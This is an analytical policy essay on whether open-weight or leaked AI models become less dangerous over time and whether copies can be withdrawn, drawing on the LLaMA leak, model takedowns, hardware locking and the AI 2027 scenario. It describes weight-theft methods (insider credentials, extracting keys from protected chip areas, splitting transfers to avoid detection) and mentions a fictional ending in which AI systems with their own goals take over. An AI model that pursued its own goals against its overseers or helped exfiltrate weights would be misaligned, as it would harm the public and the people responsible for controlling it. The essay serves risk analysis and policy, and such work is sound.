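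The security researcher Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks the debate pays too much attention to the hardest technical feats. He argues that no single task holds most criminal groups back, and that a private model could help them with many tasks at once. He imagines one person managing a team of hacking agents through a break-in and checking on them only occasionally. The NCSC's findings fit this picture better than one of criminals finding new flaws in browsers. If he is right, a model well behind the frontier, running on a modest number of chips, can already do much of the damage.

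Small actors also use the same models to defend themselves. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's test agents broke into its systems in 2026. A hospital could in principle do the same, but it would need staff who know how to set the model up, and a ransomware gang is more likely to have people with that skill.

### Biology

The hard part of making a biological weapon may be the laboratory work. A model can describe a procedure, but someone has to carry it out with materials and living cells, and much of the skill this takes is learned through practice and hard to write down.

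In CAISI's tests, the open model GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct.

In tests of planning on paper, access to a model has had large effects. For the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked groups to draw up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 per cent. The groups were small. Graders marked only the written plans, so the trial doesn't show that anyone could have carried them out.

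*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial in which 153 novices were randomly assigned to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. They attempted harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). On the separate task of growing cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

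So few people completed the whole sequence that the trial could have detected only an enormous effect on completion. The pooled estimate is more informative, but its range includes both a slight hindrance and a serious boost. The trial does show that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists over a summer.

The results are also more than a year old, and the open models of December 2026 are well ahead of the closed ones the participants used. A better model might close more of the gap, for example by explaining from a photograph why an experiment failed, but it still couldn't supply the laboratory. A copy would probably matter most to people who have some training and access to equipment but lack one or two specialised skills, and trials on novices are a poor guide to how much it would help them. Such people need advice and hardly any computing power, so the remaining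 obstacles are the filtering of training data before a release and the difficulty of getting the materials.

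## How the danger of a copy changes over time

A small actor's downloaded or stolen copy of a model can become more or less dangerous over time, even though the file stays the same. Developers keep releasing better models, so the copy falls behind and defenders get tools more capable than it. Meanwhile, its holder can get more out of it as fine-tuning methods and the software for running it improve and chips get cheaper. Whether the copy stays dangerous depends partly on which of these changes is faster, though for some kinds of harm it hardly matters how the copy compares with newer models.

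### An old model that learned to reason

Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Two months later OpenAI released the first version of o1, a reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers, which makes it much better at mathematics and programming. Meta could hardly have tested Llama for this skill before publication, because there was no public method for producing it.

The method soon became public and cheap. In February 2025 a Stanford-led group used a dataset called s1 to show that about 1,000 worked solutions were enough to teach an ordinary model to reason at length. Anyone with a copy of Llama could try the same method.

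*Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger effort, in which Llama 3.1 405B was trained further on about five million examples, 3.5 million of them containing written-out reasoning. This took 71,616 chip-hours, or about 16 days on 192 Nvidia B200s, and would cost about $290,000 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. Meta reported using about 31 million H100-hours to train the original, so even if a B200 does the work of three H100s, the further training took less than 1 per cent as much computing.

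With reasoning switched on, the new model scored 82 per cent on a hard American school mathematics contest and 71 per cent on graduate-level science questions. With reasoning off, it scored 11 and 39 per cent. These differences may overstate the gain from retraining, because the lower scores come from the retrained model with its reasoning off, not from Meta's original. Cogito 405B, another group's reasoning version of the same Llama model, scored only 41 per cent on the mathematics contest, so the result also depends a lot on who does the training.

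Hermes 4 probably added little to what small actors could do, because they could already download DeepSeek's R1, which scored higher on both tests. But if nobody had published an open reasoning model, a reworked Llama like Hermes 4 would have been the best one available. If a settlement stopped open releases, small actors would likewise have to rely on old files, and improving those files would become worthwhile.

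### What else a holder can gain

Fine-tuning mostly brings out capabilities that are already in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 finding by Jain and others that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's underlying capabilities and rarely changes them. It can therefore improve a model most when the weights contain a lot of knowledge that the model uses badly, and much less when the developer filtered the relevant material out of the training data.

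Developers can try to estimate before release how dangerous a model could become. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss by fine-tuning it to be as dangerous as possible, but *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) acknowledges that the attempt may have fallen short. Better training data could have raised the results, as could software that helps the model keep track of its work and delegate tasks to other copies. Restoring the material that OpenAI had filtered out might also have raised them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* likewise warns that comparing a model with others on release day does not settle how much harm its release could cause later.

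A harness is the software around a model that lets it run code, open files, remember earlier work and carry out long tasks. Aspen Digital, a technology-policy programme of the Aspen Institute, reports that the security researcher Niels Provos used a harness to reproduce some of Claude Mythos Preview's findings with weaker Claude models. Those models are closed, but a harness is ordinary software and can also work with open-weight models. The security start-up Aisle claims to have matched or beaten Mythos Preview on some programs using widely available and open models, though it has a product to sell.

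Cheaper hardware helps people who use a model for mass labour more than those who use it for advice. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years. If that rate continued for ten years, the cost of running the same model would fall 32-fold. The campaign of 10,000 agents described earlier would cost about $37,500 a month instead of $1.2 million. Somebody who only wants advice would save very little, because a few hundred answers are already cheap.

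### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why abilities spread while leaders stay ahead. In their model,

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

where f_h converts dollars into computing operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips raise f_h and better training methods raise f_a. This has two consequences:

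- **Access effect:** reaching a given level of performance costs less over time. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- **Performance effect:** a given budget buys better performance over time, so the biggest spenders reach new abilities first.

Suppose a dangerous ability appears above some level of performance. A large company reaches that level first, then a medium-sized one, and eventually an individual. By then, the large company has moved well beyond it and may have used its better models to prepare defences. An open release or a leak lets smaller actors reach that level sooner.

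The leaders' advantage disappears if performance on a task hits a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on that task gains almost nothing, and everyone else catches up. Dangerous tasks can have ceilings too. Once a model gives correct and complete instructions for some procedure, a better model can't improve on them much. A copy that can do this will stay about as useful for that task as the best model, even ten years later.

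### Relative and absolute dangers

A danger is relative if defenders with better AI can stay ahead of it, and absolute if a fixed amount of help is enough to cause the harm, whatever AI the defenders have. When better models overtake a copy, this reduces only its relative dangers.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an extreme example of an absolute danger. He imagines that physicists had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even a government with much better physicists would have no way to protect its cities. He calls this a "Type-1 vulnerability", a technology so destructive and easy to use that the few people who want mass destruction would almost certainly cause it, unless governments became far better at stopping them.

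A technology that is harder to use can be just as dangerous if it is more destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one crude atomic bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. He leaves open whether such a technology can be discovered. A vulnerability can end when protection becomes affordable, but it is permanent if no protection is possible.

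Hacking is a relative danger for organisations that install fixes quickly and close to an absolute one for the rest. An AI model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the program's maker, who has the source code and can look first, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. Pilz and colleagues expect that leading developers could find flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker models. But WannaCry hit computers that lacked a two-month-old update, and even the best defensive AI can't protect a computer that doesn't get the fix. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* adds that attackers have stronger incentives than defenders to automate their work and face fewer barriers.

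Engineered pathogens are closer to an absolute danger. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. A better model might design a vaccine in days, but people would still have to test it and then manufacture and deliver billions of doses. Defenders also have to prepare for many pathogens, because the attacker chooses which one to use.

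Some biological defences work regardless of who has the better AI. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse to make a dangerous sequence, however good the customer's model is, and a well-fitting mask protects against airborne diseases that nobody has seen before. Such defences raise the amount of help an attacker needs, so an absolute danger isn't necessarily permanent. It ends when an attacker needs more help than the copy can give. Giving defenders a better model is not enough by itself to end it.

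### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed treating the gap between frontier and widely available models as an "adaptation buffer". This buffer is the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide spread, when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

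Toner argues that a policy aimed at the frontier can concentrate on the few largest training runs, while a policy aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, has to cover more and more people as that ability gets cheaper. She compares the second case to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anybody with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that real nuclear controls have been somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

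Toner concludes that trying to permanently prevent a fixed ability from spreading would be oppressive and ineffective, and that governments should instead use the time before it spreads to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already defined adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of spread of a given ability. Toner's examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and building the capacity to produce vaccines quickly. She also supports delaying open releases and improving forecasts, because both give defenders more time.

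The Llama case shows a weakness in measuring the buffer by the lag between closed and open models. If a new ability comes from a better method applied after the main training, small actors who already have a suitable model may only need to learn the method, without waiting for a new open release. Toner acknowledges that new techniques might suddenly make models that have already spread much better at hacking.

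### What defenders did with the time in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing, but did not release it to the public. According to Just Security, the programme was meant to give defenders a head start, although at least one group gained unauthorised access to the model through one of Anthropic's vendors.

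Companies that owned the code they were checking fixed many flaws in that time. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was generally available, to fix more than 2,100 in three weeks.

Open-source software, which many companies depend on but volunteers often maintain, did much worse. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 97. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 fixes, according to its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Over those 164 days maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three. The number of reported flaws with no known fix rose from about 1,500 to 4,450.

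The real backlog may be smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside checking, so some may be mistaken, and it probably misses some fixes. But the dashboard doesn't count how many users have installed the fixes. In May, several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

By the autumn, the open-weight GLM-5.3 was building nearly as many complete browser exploits as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test. The buffer before an open-weight model had that ability lasted about half a year, and when it ended, about seven in eight of the reported flaws in open-source software had no known fix.

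Users are not catching up either. Aspen Digital reports that the median time organisations take to deal with a flaw on the US government's list of known exploited flaws has risen from 32 days to 43. Among the flaws that attackers exploit, the first attack comes on average less than a day after disclosure.

The US government ordered its civilian agencies to fix the riskiest flaws first, and in July it announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate reports and fixes. Aspen Digital thinks the government has still put more effort into restricting models than into helping operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic has said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

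Progress on biological defences is harder to measure. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens. If open models followed at the usual lag, they would have reached that level well before December 2026. Stockpiles and vaccine factories take years to build, so a buffer of a few months is far too short unless governments act on forecasts.

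### What a freeze changes

Suppose a settlement stops both open releases and the training of more capable closed models. Existing copies would stop falling behind the best models, and their holders could keep improving them. Whether this is worse than having no freeze depends on what would have happened without one.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Small actors start with a copy six months behind the frontier. Without a freeze, the frontier advances by twelve months' worth of progress a year. Better methods add three months' worth a year to an old copy.

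| Over two years | Small actors' gain in ability | Distance behind the best closed models at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Everything continues | 24 months' worth | 6 months |
| Only open releases stop | 6 months' worth | 24 months |
| Everything stops, and only small actors use better methods | 6 months' worth | None |
| Everything stops, and defenders use the same methods | 6 months' worth | 6 months |

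If open releases continue and closed models keep improving, the falling rank of an old copy gives no protection, because small actors can replace it with a newer one. The fall in rank helps only if open releases stop while closed models improve. Compared with that case, a freeze on both stops defenders from extending their lead. Compared with letting both continue, a freeze greatly slows the growth of what small actors can do, which matters most for dangers that depend on a copy's absolute capability rather than its rank.

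The bottom two rows differ only in whether the settlement lets defenders keep improving how they use existing models. An agreement that banned this research would restrain the parties that obey it, while people with private copies carried on. The defenders' lead would then shrink until the old copies had nothing more to give. How soon that would happen is unknown, since nobody in 2024 could have said how much reasoning training would add to Llama. (Pilz and colleagues point out that a long pause also lets more actors train dangerous models themselves, which is a separate problem for the agreement.)

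The freeze also gives defenders time, and in software they may need time more than they need better AI. Frontier models find flaws much faster than people fix them. At their pace from May to November, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the flaws already reported, even if no more arrived. Anthropic's models have also found tens of thousands of possible flaws that nobody has checked. If maintainers worked a third as fast as the business customers did, they would clear the reported backlog in under five months.

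A model of fixed skill can find only so many flaws in a given program. During a freeze, defenders could therefore fix all the flaws that copies are able to find, provided that they check new code before releasing it and that users install the fixes. If open releases continued, each better copy would find flaws that earlier ones had missed, and defenders would have to keep fixing them.

Even a slow decline in danger greatly lowers the total risk over a long settlement. If the chance of a catastrophe from old copies stayed at 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one over fifty years would be 39 per cent (1 − 0.99^50). If better defences halved the yearly chance every five years, the total would stay below 8 per cent however long the settlement lasted.

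A freeze is therefore likely to help defenders if they can keep getting better at using existing models, somebody pays for the repairs, and old systems get updated or replaced. It helps people misusing the copies if much of the copies' ability is still untapped, if private research continues after defenders have stopped theirs, or if the harm depends on running many agents and chips keep getting cheaper.

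In biology, a freeze on frontier development helps if the available copies are still too weak to guide a skilled team to a pandemic pathogen and countries build their defences before better methods close that gap. If a copy can already guide such a team, a freeze leaves the danger in place, and the time gained is useful only for measures such as screening DNA orders, stockpiling equipment and building vaccine factories.

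## Whether released or leaked copies can be withdrawn

If time doesn't make a copy harmless, somebody would have to take it back. They could aim at any of four things:

1. delete every copy
2. stop distribution, so that nobody new gets one
3. disable the copies, so that the files survive but no longer work
4. remove what the copies need in order to run, mainly chips

The first three aims concern the files. The fourth depends on governments controlling hardware, which is a matter for treaties. When Bengio and colleagues conclude that nobody can recall a published model, they are referring to the first aim, and a settlement might work without fully achieving it.

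*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, points out that a developer loses control of each copy of a model once someone downloads it. It therefore matters how many copies there are and who has them.

### The LLaMA leak of March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes with up to 65 billion weights. According to CyberScoop, it gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March someone posted a link to a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Everyone who downloads a torrent also passes pieces of it on to others, so there is no central server to shut down.

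In an interview for The Verge on 6 March, an independent developer known as shawwn said the torrent was going to take more than 16 hours. While waiting, shawwn looked through the partly downloaded files and found that the leaker had accidentally included the download link Meta had sent them. The link still worked, and it delivered the model from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second. At two bytes per weight, all four sizes of the model total about 236 gigabytes, which would take 18 minutes to download at that speed.

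shawwn told everyone about the link, and Meta switched it off within two hours. Ninety minutes later shawwn had copied all the files to a Cloudflare storage service that charges nothing for downloads, and had changed a public download script to fetch them from there. The announcement drew more than 140,000 views, and shawwn assumed that thousands of people got the model this way. shawwn also thought Meta could trace the leaker by comparing links. That might have deterred the next leaker, but it wouldn't have brought the files back.

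On 20 March, 17 days after the post on 4chan, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a takedown notice through a company called OpSec Online. Meta claimed copyright in LLaMA and asked GitHub to remove shawwn's download script and act against the account. GitHub removed the script and all the copies other users had made of it, 403 repositories in total. But the repositories only offered a way to fetch the weights, which were stored elsewhere, and the notice did nothing about the torrents.

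Even this success was temporary. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* reports that shawwn filed a counter-notice arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright. After a counter-notice, GitHub waits 10 to 14 days and then restores the material unless the copyright owner goes to court, according to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*. GitHub restored the script, and Meta appears not to have sued.

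By then people were building on LLaMA. Stanford researchers spent under $600 fine-tuning it into a chatbot called Alpaca. They soon took the chatbot offline, but the Centre for Future Generations notes that the instructions for recreating it stayed on GitHub.

In June the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, what Meta had done to track them, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's servers instead. They thought Meta should have known that the model would spread, and assumed that it would now always be available to criminals.

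Meta had less and less reason to want the leaked weights back. Fortune (2023) reported within days of the leak that the company would not give up its open research practices, and in July Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for nearly anyone to use.

The leak is therefore a poor test of what a determined government could do, because Meta had little to lose and didn't sue, and nobody thought LLaMA could help cause a catastrophe. It is a much better test of whether a company can act quickly enough to contain a leak. Meta reacted to the exposed link about as fast as a company can, and one person undid the effect of its response in 90 minutes.

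### Models that their publishers withdrew

Publishers have since withdrawn several models they had released on purpose. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face.

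A licence can rule out even the weak legal tools Meta had. According to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company released a speech generator on 25 August 2025 and removed its code by 5 September, after finding that people had used it in ways Microsoft hadn't intended. AEmotion Studio now hosts a copy with the missing code restored. Microsoft had released the software under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute it, so it has no obvious copyright claim against AEmotion Studio.

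The training data for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from the company Runway, included images of child sexual abuse, and criminals used the model to make more. In 2024 a group of AI safety experts asked the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and Civitai why they still hosted it. It then disappeared from Hugging Face, where people had downloaded it more than six million times in the previous month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Civitai kept it, along with hundreds of models derived from it.

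Other people soon put the model back on Hugging Face. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers the original file and, as proof, gives its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents that changes if the file does. By November 2025 another copy, on Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page, showed a count of 2.36 million, which appears to be monthly downloads. If so, downloads there fell by about 60 per cent, but there is no way to tell how much of the fall came from the withdrawal and how much from a year of newer image generators.

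The largest removal on record involved smaller files. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models that imitate real people, most of them female celebrities, because users were making sexual images of them without consent. University of Zurich researchers found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that volunteers uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face under names like "Test model" that hid their purpose. To find one, people had to search a separate website for its old name, link or hash.

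Only about a tenth of the models are known to have reappeared on Hugging Face, though others may be on other sites or on private disks. The removal is still the nearest thing to a successful recall of published models, and it relied on payment companies putting pressure on one platform. Hugging Face could use the same hashes to find and delete the copies, but this would not catch any file that somebody had changed even trivially.

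### Gun files, bombs and a virus

Governments have tried to take back dangerous things before. The results depended mostly on whether they were recalling information, material or skill.

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas non-profit led by Cody Wilson, published the files for the Liberator, a plastic handgun that anyone with a 3D printer could make. Three days later the State Department demanded that Wilson remove them and the files for nine other gun parts, arguing that publication broke arms export rules. By then people had downloaded the Liberator files more than 100,000 times, according to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Wilson complied, but told a reporter that removing the files from all public access "might be an impossible standard".

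*Blueprints for 3D handgun take refuge in Pirate Bay* (Macpherson, 2013) reported that the handgun files were on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, the day after Wilson took them down. The site's operators said they had never removed a torrent under outside pressure. AIwire (2013) saw no sign that Mega, the file-sharing site that had served the original downloads, would delete them either. In 2018 the government dropped its objection in a settlement. A judge in Seattle then ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing the files, and activists moved them to another website, according to Fortune (2018).

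The files did little harm at first because the gun was bad. It fired a pistol round, but it exploded when Wilson fitted a barrel for a rifle cartridge. Other people kept improving the idea, and in 2020 a group published a much better design, the FGC-9, which rebels in Myanmar later used.

South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons and recovered the material in them. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had built six nuclear bombs and had since taken them apart. Workers had removed the highly enriched uranium, about 55 kilograms per bomb, and melted it down. The government had also destroyed most of the design documents. International inspectors compared the production records with the remaining uranium and found no sign that any was missing. This worked because the only holder wanted to disarm, and because highly enriched uranium takes a large factory to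 make and can be weighed. The engineers kept their skills, however, and in 2004 South African police arrested several engineers on charges of helping to equip Libya's secret uranium enrichment programme.

The World Health Organization, which declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, also worked to recall laboratory stocks of the virus. About 75 laboratories held it in the mid-1970s, and by the mid-1980s the organisation had persuaded all but two, one American and one Soviet, to destroy or hand over their stocks. The recall missed some vials from the 1950s, which staff found in 2014 while clearing a storeroom in Bethesda, Maryland. Two of them contained live virus.

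Scientists later undermined the recall of smallpox stocks by publishing the virus's genome in the 1990s. In 2018 a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta reported that it had made horsepox, a related virus not known to harm people, from DNA fragments ordered from a commercial supplier. The work took about half a year and cost roughly $100,000. Evans was a leading expert on such viruses, so the remaining obstacles are mainly skill and suppliers' willingness to refuse suspicious orders. Still, confining the stocks meant that for several decades only a few states could have obtained smallpox.

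A leaked model is most like the gun files, because it is information, thousands of strangers may hold it, and many of them don't want to give it up. Unlike someone with a leaked model, someone with the gun files still has to make the gun.

### Whether skill can be lost

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that even nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented. Their argument starts from the distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can write down, and tacit knowledge, which they learn by practice and from working with others. For example, people can't learn to ride a bicycle just by reading about it.

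MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers and found that their work depended heavily on judgement. Computer models did not fully capture a nuclear explosion, so designers had to decide how far to trust the results and whether a change to a tested design was small enough to be safe. New designers learned this judgement over years of working with older ones. If building a bomb required only written knowledge, destroying every bomb would achieve little, because anyone with the documents could build another.

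The history of the first atomic bombs fits this account. The Manhattan Project took about three years. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of an American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still needed four years after the war. Britain needed more than five years after its 1947 decision to build a bomb, even though British scientists had worked on the American project. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designing and testing stopped for a generation, the tacit knowledge would be lost, and anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent it to some degree.

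They did not think reinvention would be as hard as the original invention, since everybody would know it was possible and would have better computers. An American experiment in the 1960s suggests that a crude weapon may be even easier to reinvent. The Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and within about three years they had a credible design. But they did not have to build it, and much of the tacit knowledge is about how to build a bomb.

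A later case supports MacKenzie and Spinardi on that point. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a secret warhead material called Fogbank, which it had last produced in 1989. It had kept few records, and most of the people who had made the material had left. The new batches failed until engineers discovered that the old process had depended on an impurity that nobody had known was important.

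Model weights look like the opposite case. A model that practises breaking into computers during training acquires something like a skilled person's judgement, which the developer saves in a file. The file will work as well in 2046 as it does now, whereas a team's skill is lost when its members retire. Copying the file also produces another expert for free, without anyone having to train an apprentice. On this view, weights prevent the one kind of forgetting that MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument relied on.

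That is largely right for skills a model can practise on a computer, but running LLaMA did require a little tacit skill at first. Its first users found its answers so poor that many decided the model was useless. shawwn traced the problem to the default settings in Meta's software, which picked words too randomly and did nothing to stop the model repeating itself. Correcting them took specialised knowledge, but shawwn put the corrections into public code within days, and everyone else could then use them.

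MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument still applies to laboratory work, because a copy can't preserve skills that people never write down. It also applies to training frontier models, which depends partly on the unwritten knowledge of a few thousand employees. If a settlement stopped such training for thirty years, much of that knowledge could be forgotten, though the surviving copies could help people relearn it.

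### Weights built to stop working

Developers can disable copies only if they prepare for it. One way is to tie the weights to particular hardware. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a server. When someone wants to run the model, a protected area inside their chip sends the server proof that the chip is genuine and is running approved software. The server then sends the key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area. The owner of the machine gets the model's answers but never sees the weights.

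To disable the copies, the developer stops the server from sending keys. If each key lasts 30 days, every copy stops working within 30 days. Expiry has to depend on something like these keys because a model's weights are just numbers in a file and can't track the date. A program could check the date before running the model, but the computer's owner can change the date or delete the check.

Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, altered models so that they worked properly only on chosen hardware, for example by making them depend on how many clock cycles a chip takes for certain calculations. The models lost little speed on the authorised hardware and became much less useful elsewhere. This would hinder a thief with the wrong chips more than one who can rent the right ones.

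All of these locks fail if a holder extracts the decrypted weights even once, because the holder can then post them as an ordinary file that needs no key. In October 2025 university researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that reads the memory traffic of protected processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. They also used it to undermine the protected mode on Nvidia's AI chips.

Film studios had the same trouble with high-definition discs in 2007, when hackers published a key that unlocked them. The body that ran the discs' copy protection could withdraw the key for later discs but not for those already sold, and hackers had the next key at about the time the new discs reached the shops. Its legal demands that the social news site Digg remove the first key led thousands of users to repost it.

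Because holders can't decrypt locked weights, they also can't inspect or modify them as they can the open weights developers now publish. Locking is better suited to protecting files against theft and to closed developers that install models on customers' own machines, the setting from which Mistral's model leaked. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged the technical methods for reducing risk from open models still immature. Filtering the training data also has to happen before release.

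None of this affects copies that people already have. Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and every earlier open model are plain files that run on any suitable machine. A law requiring locks from 2027 would still leave people with the capability of late-2026 models.

### What partial withdrawal can achieve

Deleting every copy of a model is practically impossible once it has spread. If a thousand people held private copies and the police had a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, they would still expect to miss ten, and their chance of finding them all would be about one in 23,000 (0.99^1,000). The odds are good only before the file spreads. The FBI recovered Harold Martin's 50 terabytes of secret data from his home, apparently before he had passed any of it on.

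Stopping open distribution is much more realistic because, as MacCarthy argued, American law can reach the platforms and cloud services that most people use. A file missing from those services is effectively unavailable to someone who is merely curious, and companies would avoid a banned model on their lawyers' advice. Copies of very large models may already be scarce. Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per weight, and few people keep that much data for a model they can't run at home.

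A ban would also slow the improvement of old copies. The team behind Hermes 4, the reworked version of Llama, used 192 expensive chips and published its methods and results. A group that had to hide would find it harder to rent the chips, recruit people and learn from others.

How much a ban on a model helps depends on the kind of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million casual users and a hundred determined ones want the model, and the ban stops 90 per cent of the casual users and 10 per cent of the determined ones. Harms that many casual users cause, such as fake sexual images and crude scams, would fall by nearly 90 per cent. But ninety determined users would still have the model, so the ban would do little to prevent one of them from attempting a biological attack.

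The ban would also take the model first from hospitals, universities and companies, because they obey the law. Some of them use it for defence. They might accept the ban if they could get a safer, equally good replacement.

Advance warning also lets people save copies before a withdrawal takes effect. Civitai announced its policy before deleting the models and gave uploaders a short time to act. In that time, hundreds of volunteers saved copies, using software that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. Governments would probably spend months or years publicly negotiating a ban on open models, and anyone who wanted to keep one would have that long to download it.

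## Scenarios in which one actor or a few stay ahead

If nobody can take back copies of model weights, any settlement has to work while small actors still have them. Several published scenarios assume this is possible, because one company or state gets so far ahead that everyone else's models no longer matter.

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises while writing it. They chose 2027 because it was the most likely year in their forecasts, but their median dates were later, so it is fairer to judge the story by the order of its events than by their dates.

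The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, AI systems with goals of their own take over and kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain stops to get its AI under control, and the United States ends up dominating the world.

### One theft, then tighter security

At the start of 2026 in the story, OpenBrain's defences are at level 2 on RAND's scale, enough to stop opportunistic hackers. Later that year they reach level 3, which should stop criminal groups and most insiders. Chinese intelligence thinks it can beat level 3, but perhaps only once, so it waits for a better model to steal.

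In the scenario "AI 2027", China steals Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms, in February 2027. The thieves use an insider's credentials to enter about 25 servers and extract encryption keys from the chips' protected area. They copy about 4 per cent of the model from each server, so that no single transfer looks unusual, and finish in under two hours. Russia also tries and fails. The detail about the keys has held up well, since six months after the scenario came out researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that extracts keys from the protected areas of processors.

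OpenBrain then closes most of its data centres' fast internet connections. Its next model, Agent-3, is a file of about 10 terabytes, and a thief would now need more than three months to copy it. That implies a speed of about 10 megabits per second, slower than many home connections. But a thief could first shrink the file by rounding the weights. If the original uses two bytes per weight, rounding to half a byte would cut the copying time to a little over three weeks.

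### The security forecast

Romeo Dean, one of the authors, defends these events in a supplement, *Security Forecast* (2025), which splits RAND's scale into one for weights and one for secrets. A developer reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing a frontier model within two months. It reaches a given level for secrets if it has the same chance of stopping that attacker from getting more than one of the ten most valuable kilobytes of the past month's research.

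One kilobyte is a paragraph or two of text. Dean says weights involve a million times as much data as secrets, but the figures given, two terabytes a month for weights and one kilobyte for secrets, differ by a factor of two billion.

| Date in the forecast | OpenBrain: weights | OpenBrain: secrets | DeepCent: weights | DeepCent: secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
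| December 2026 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| August 2027 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

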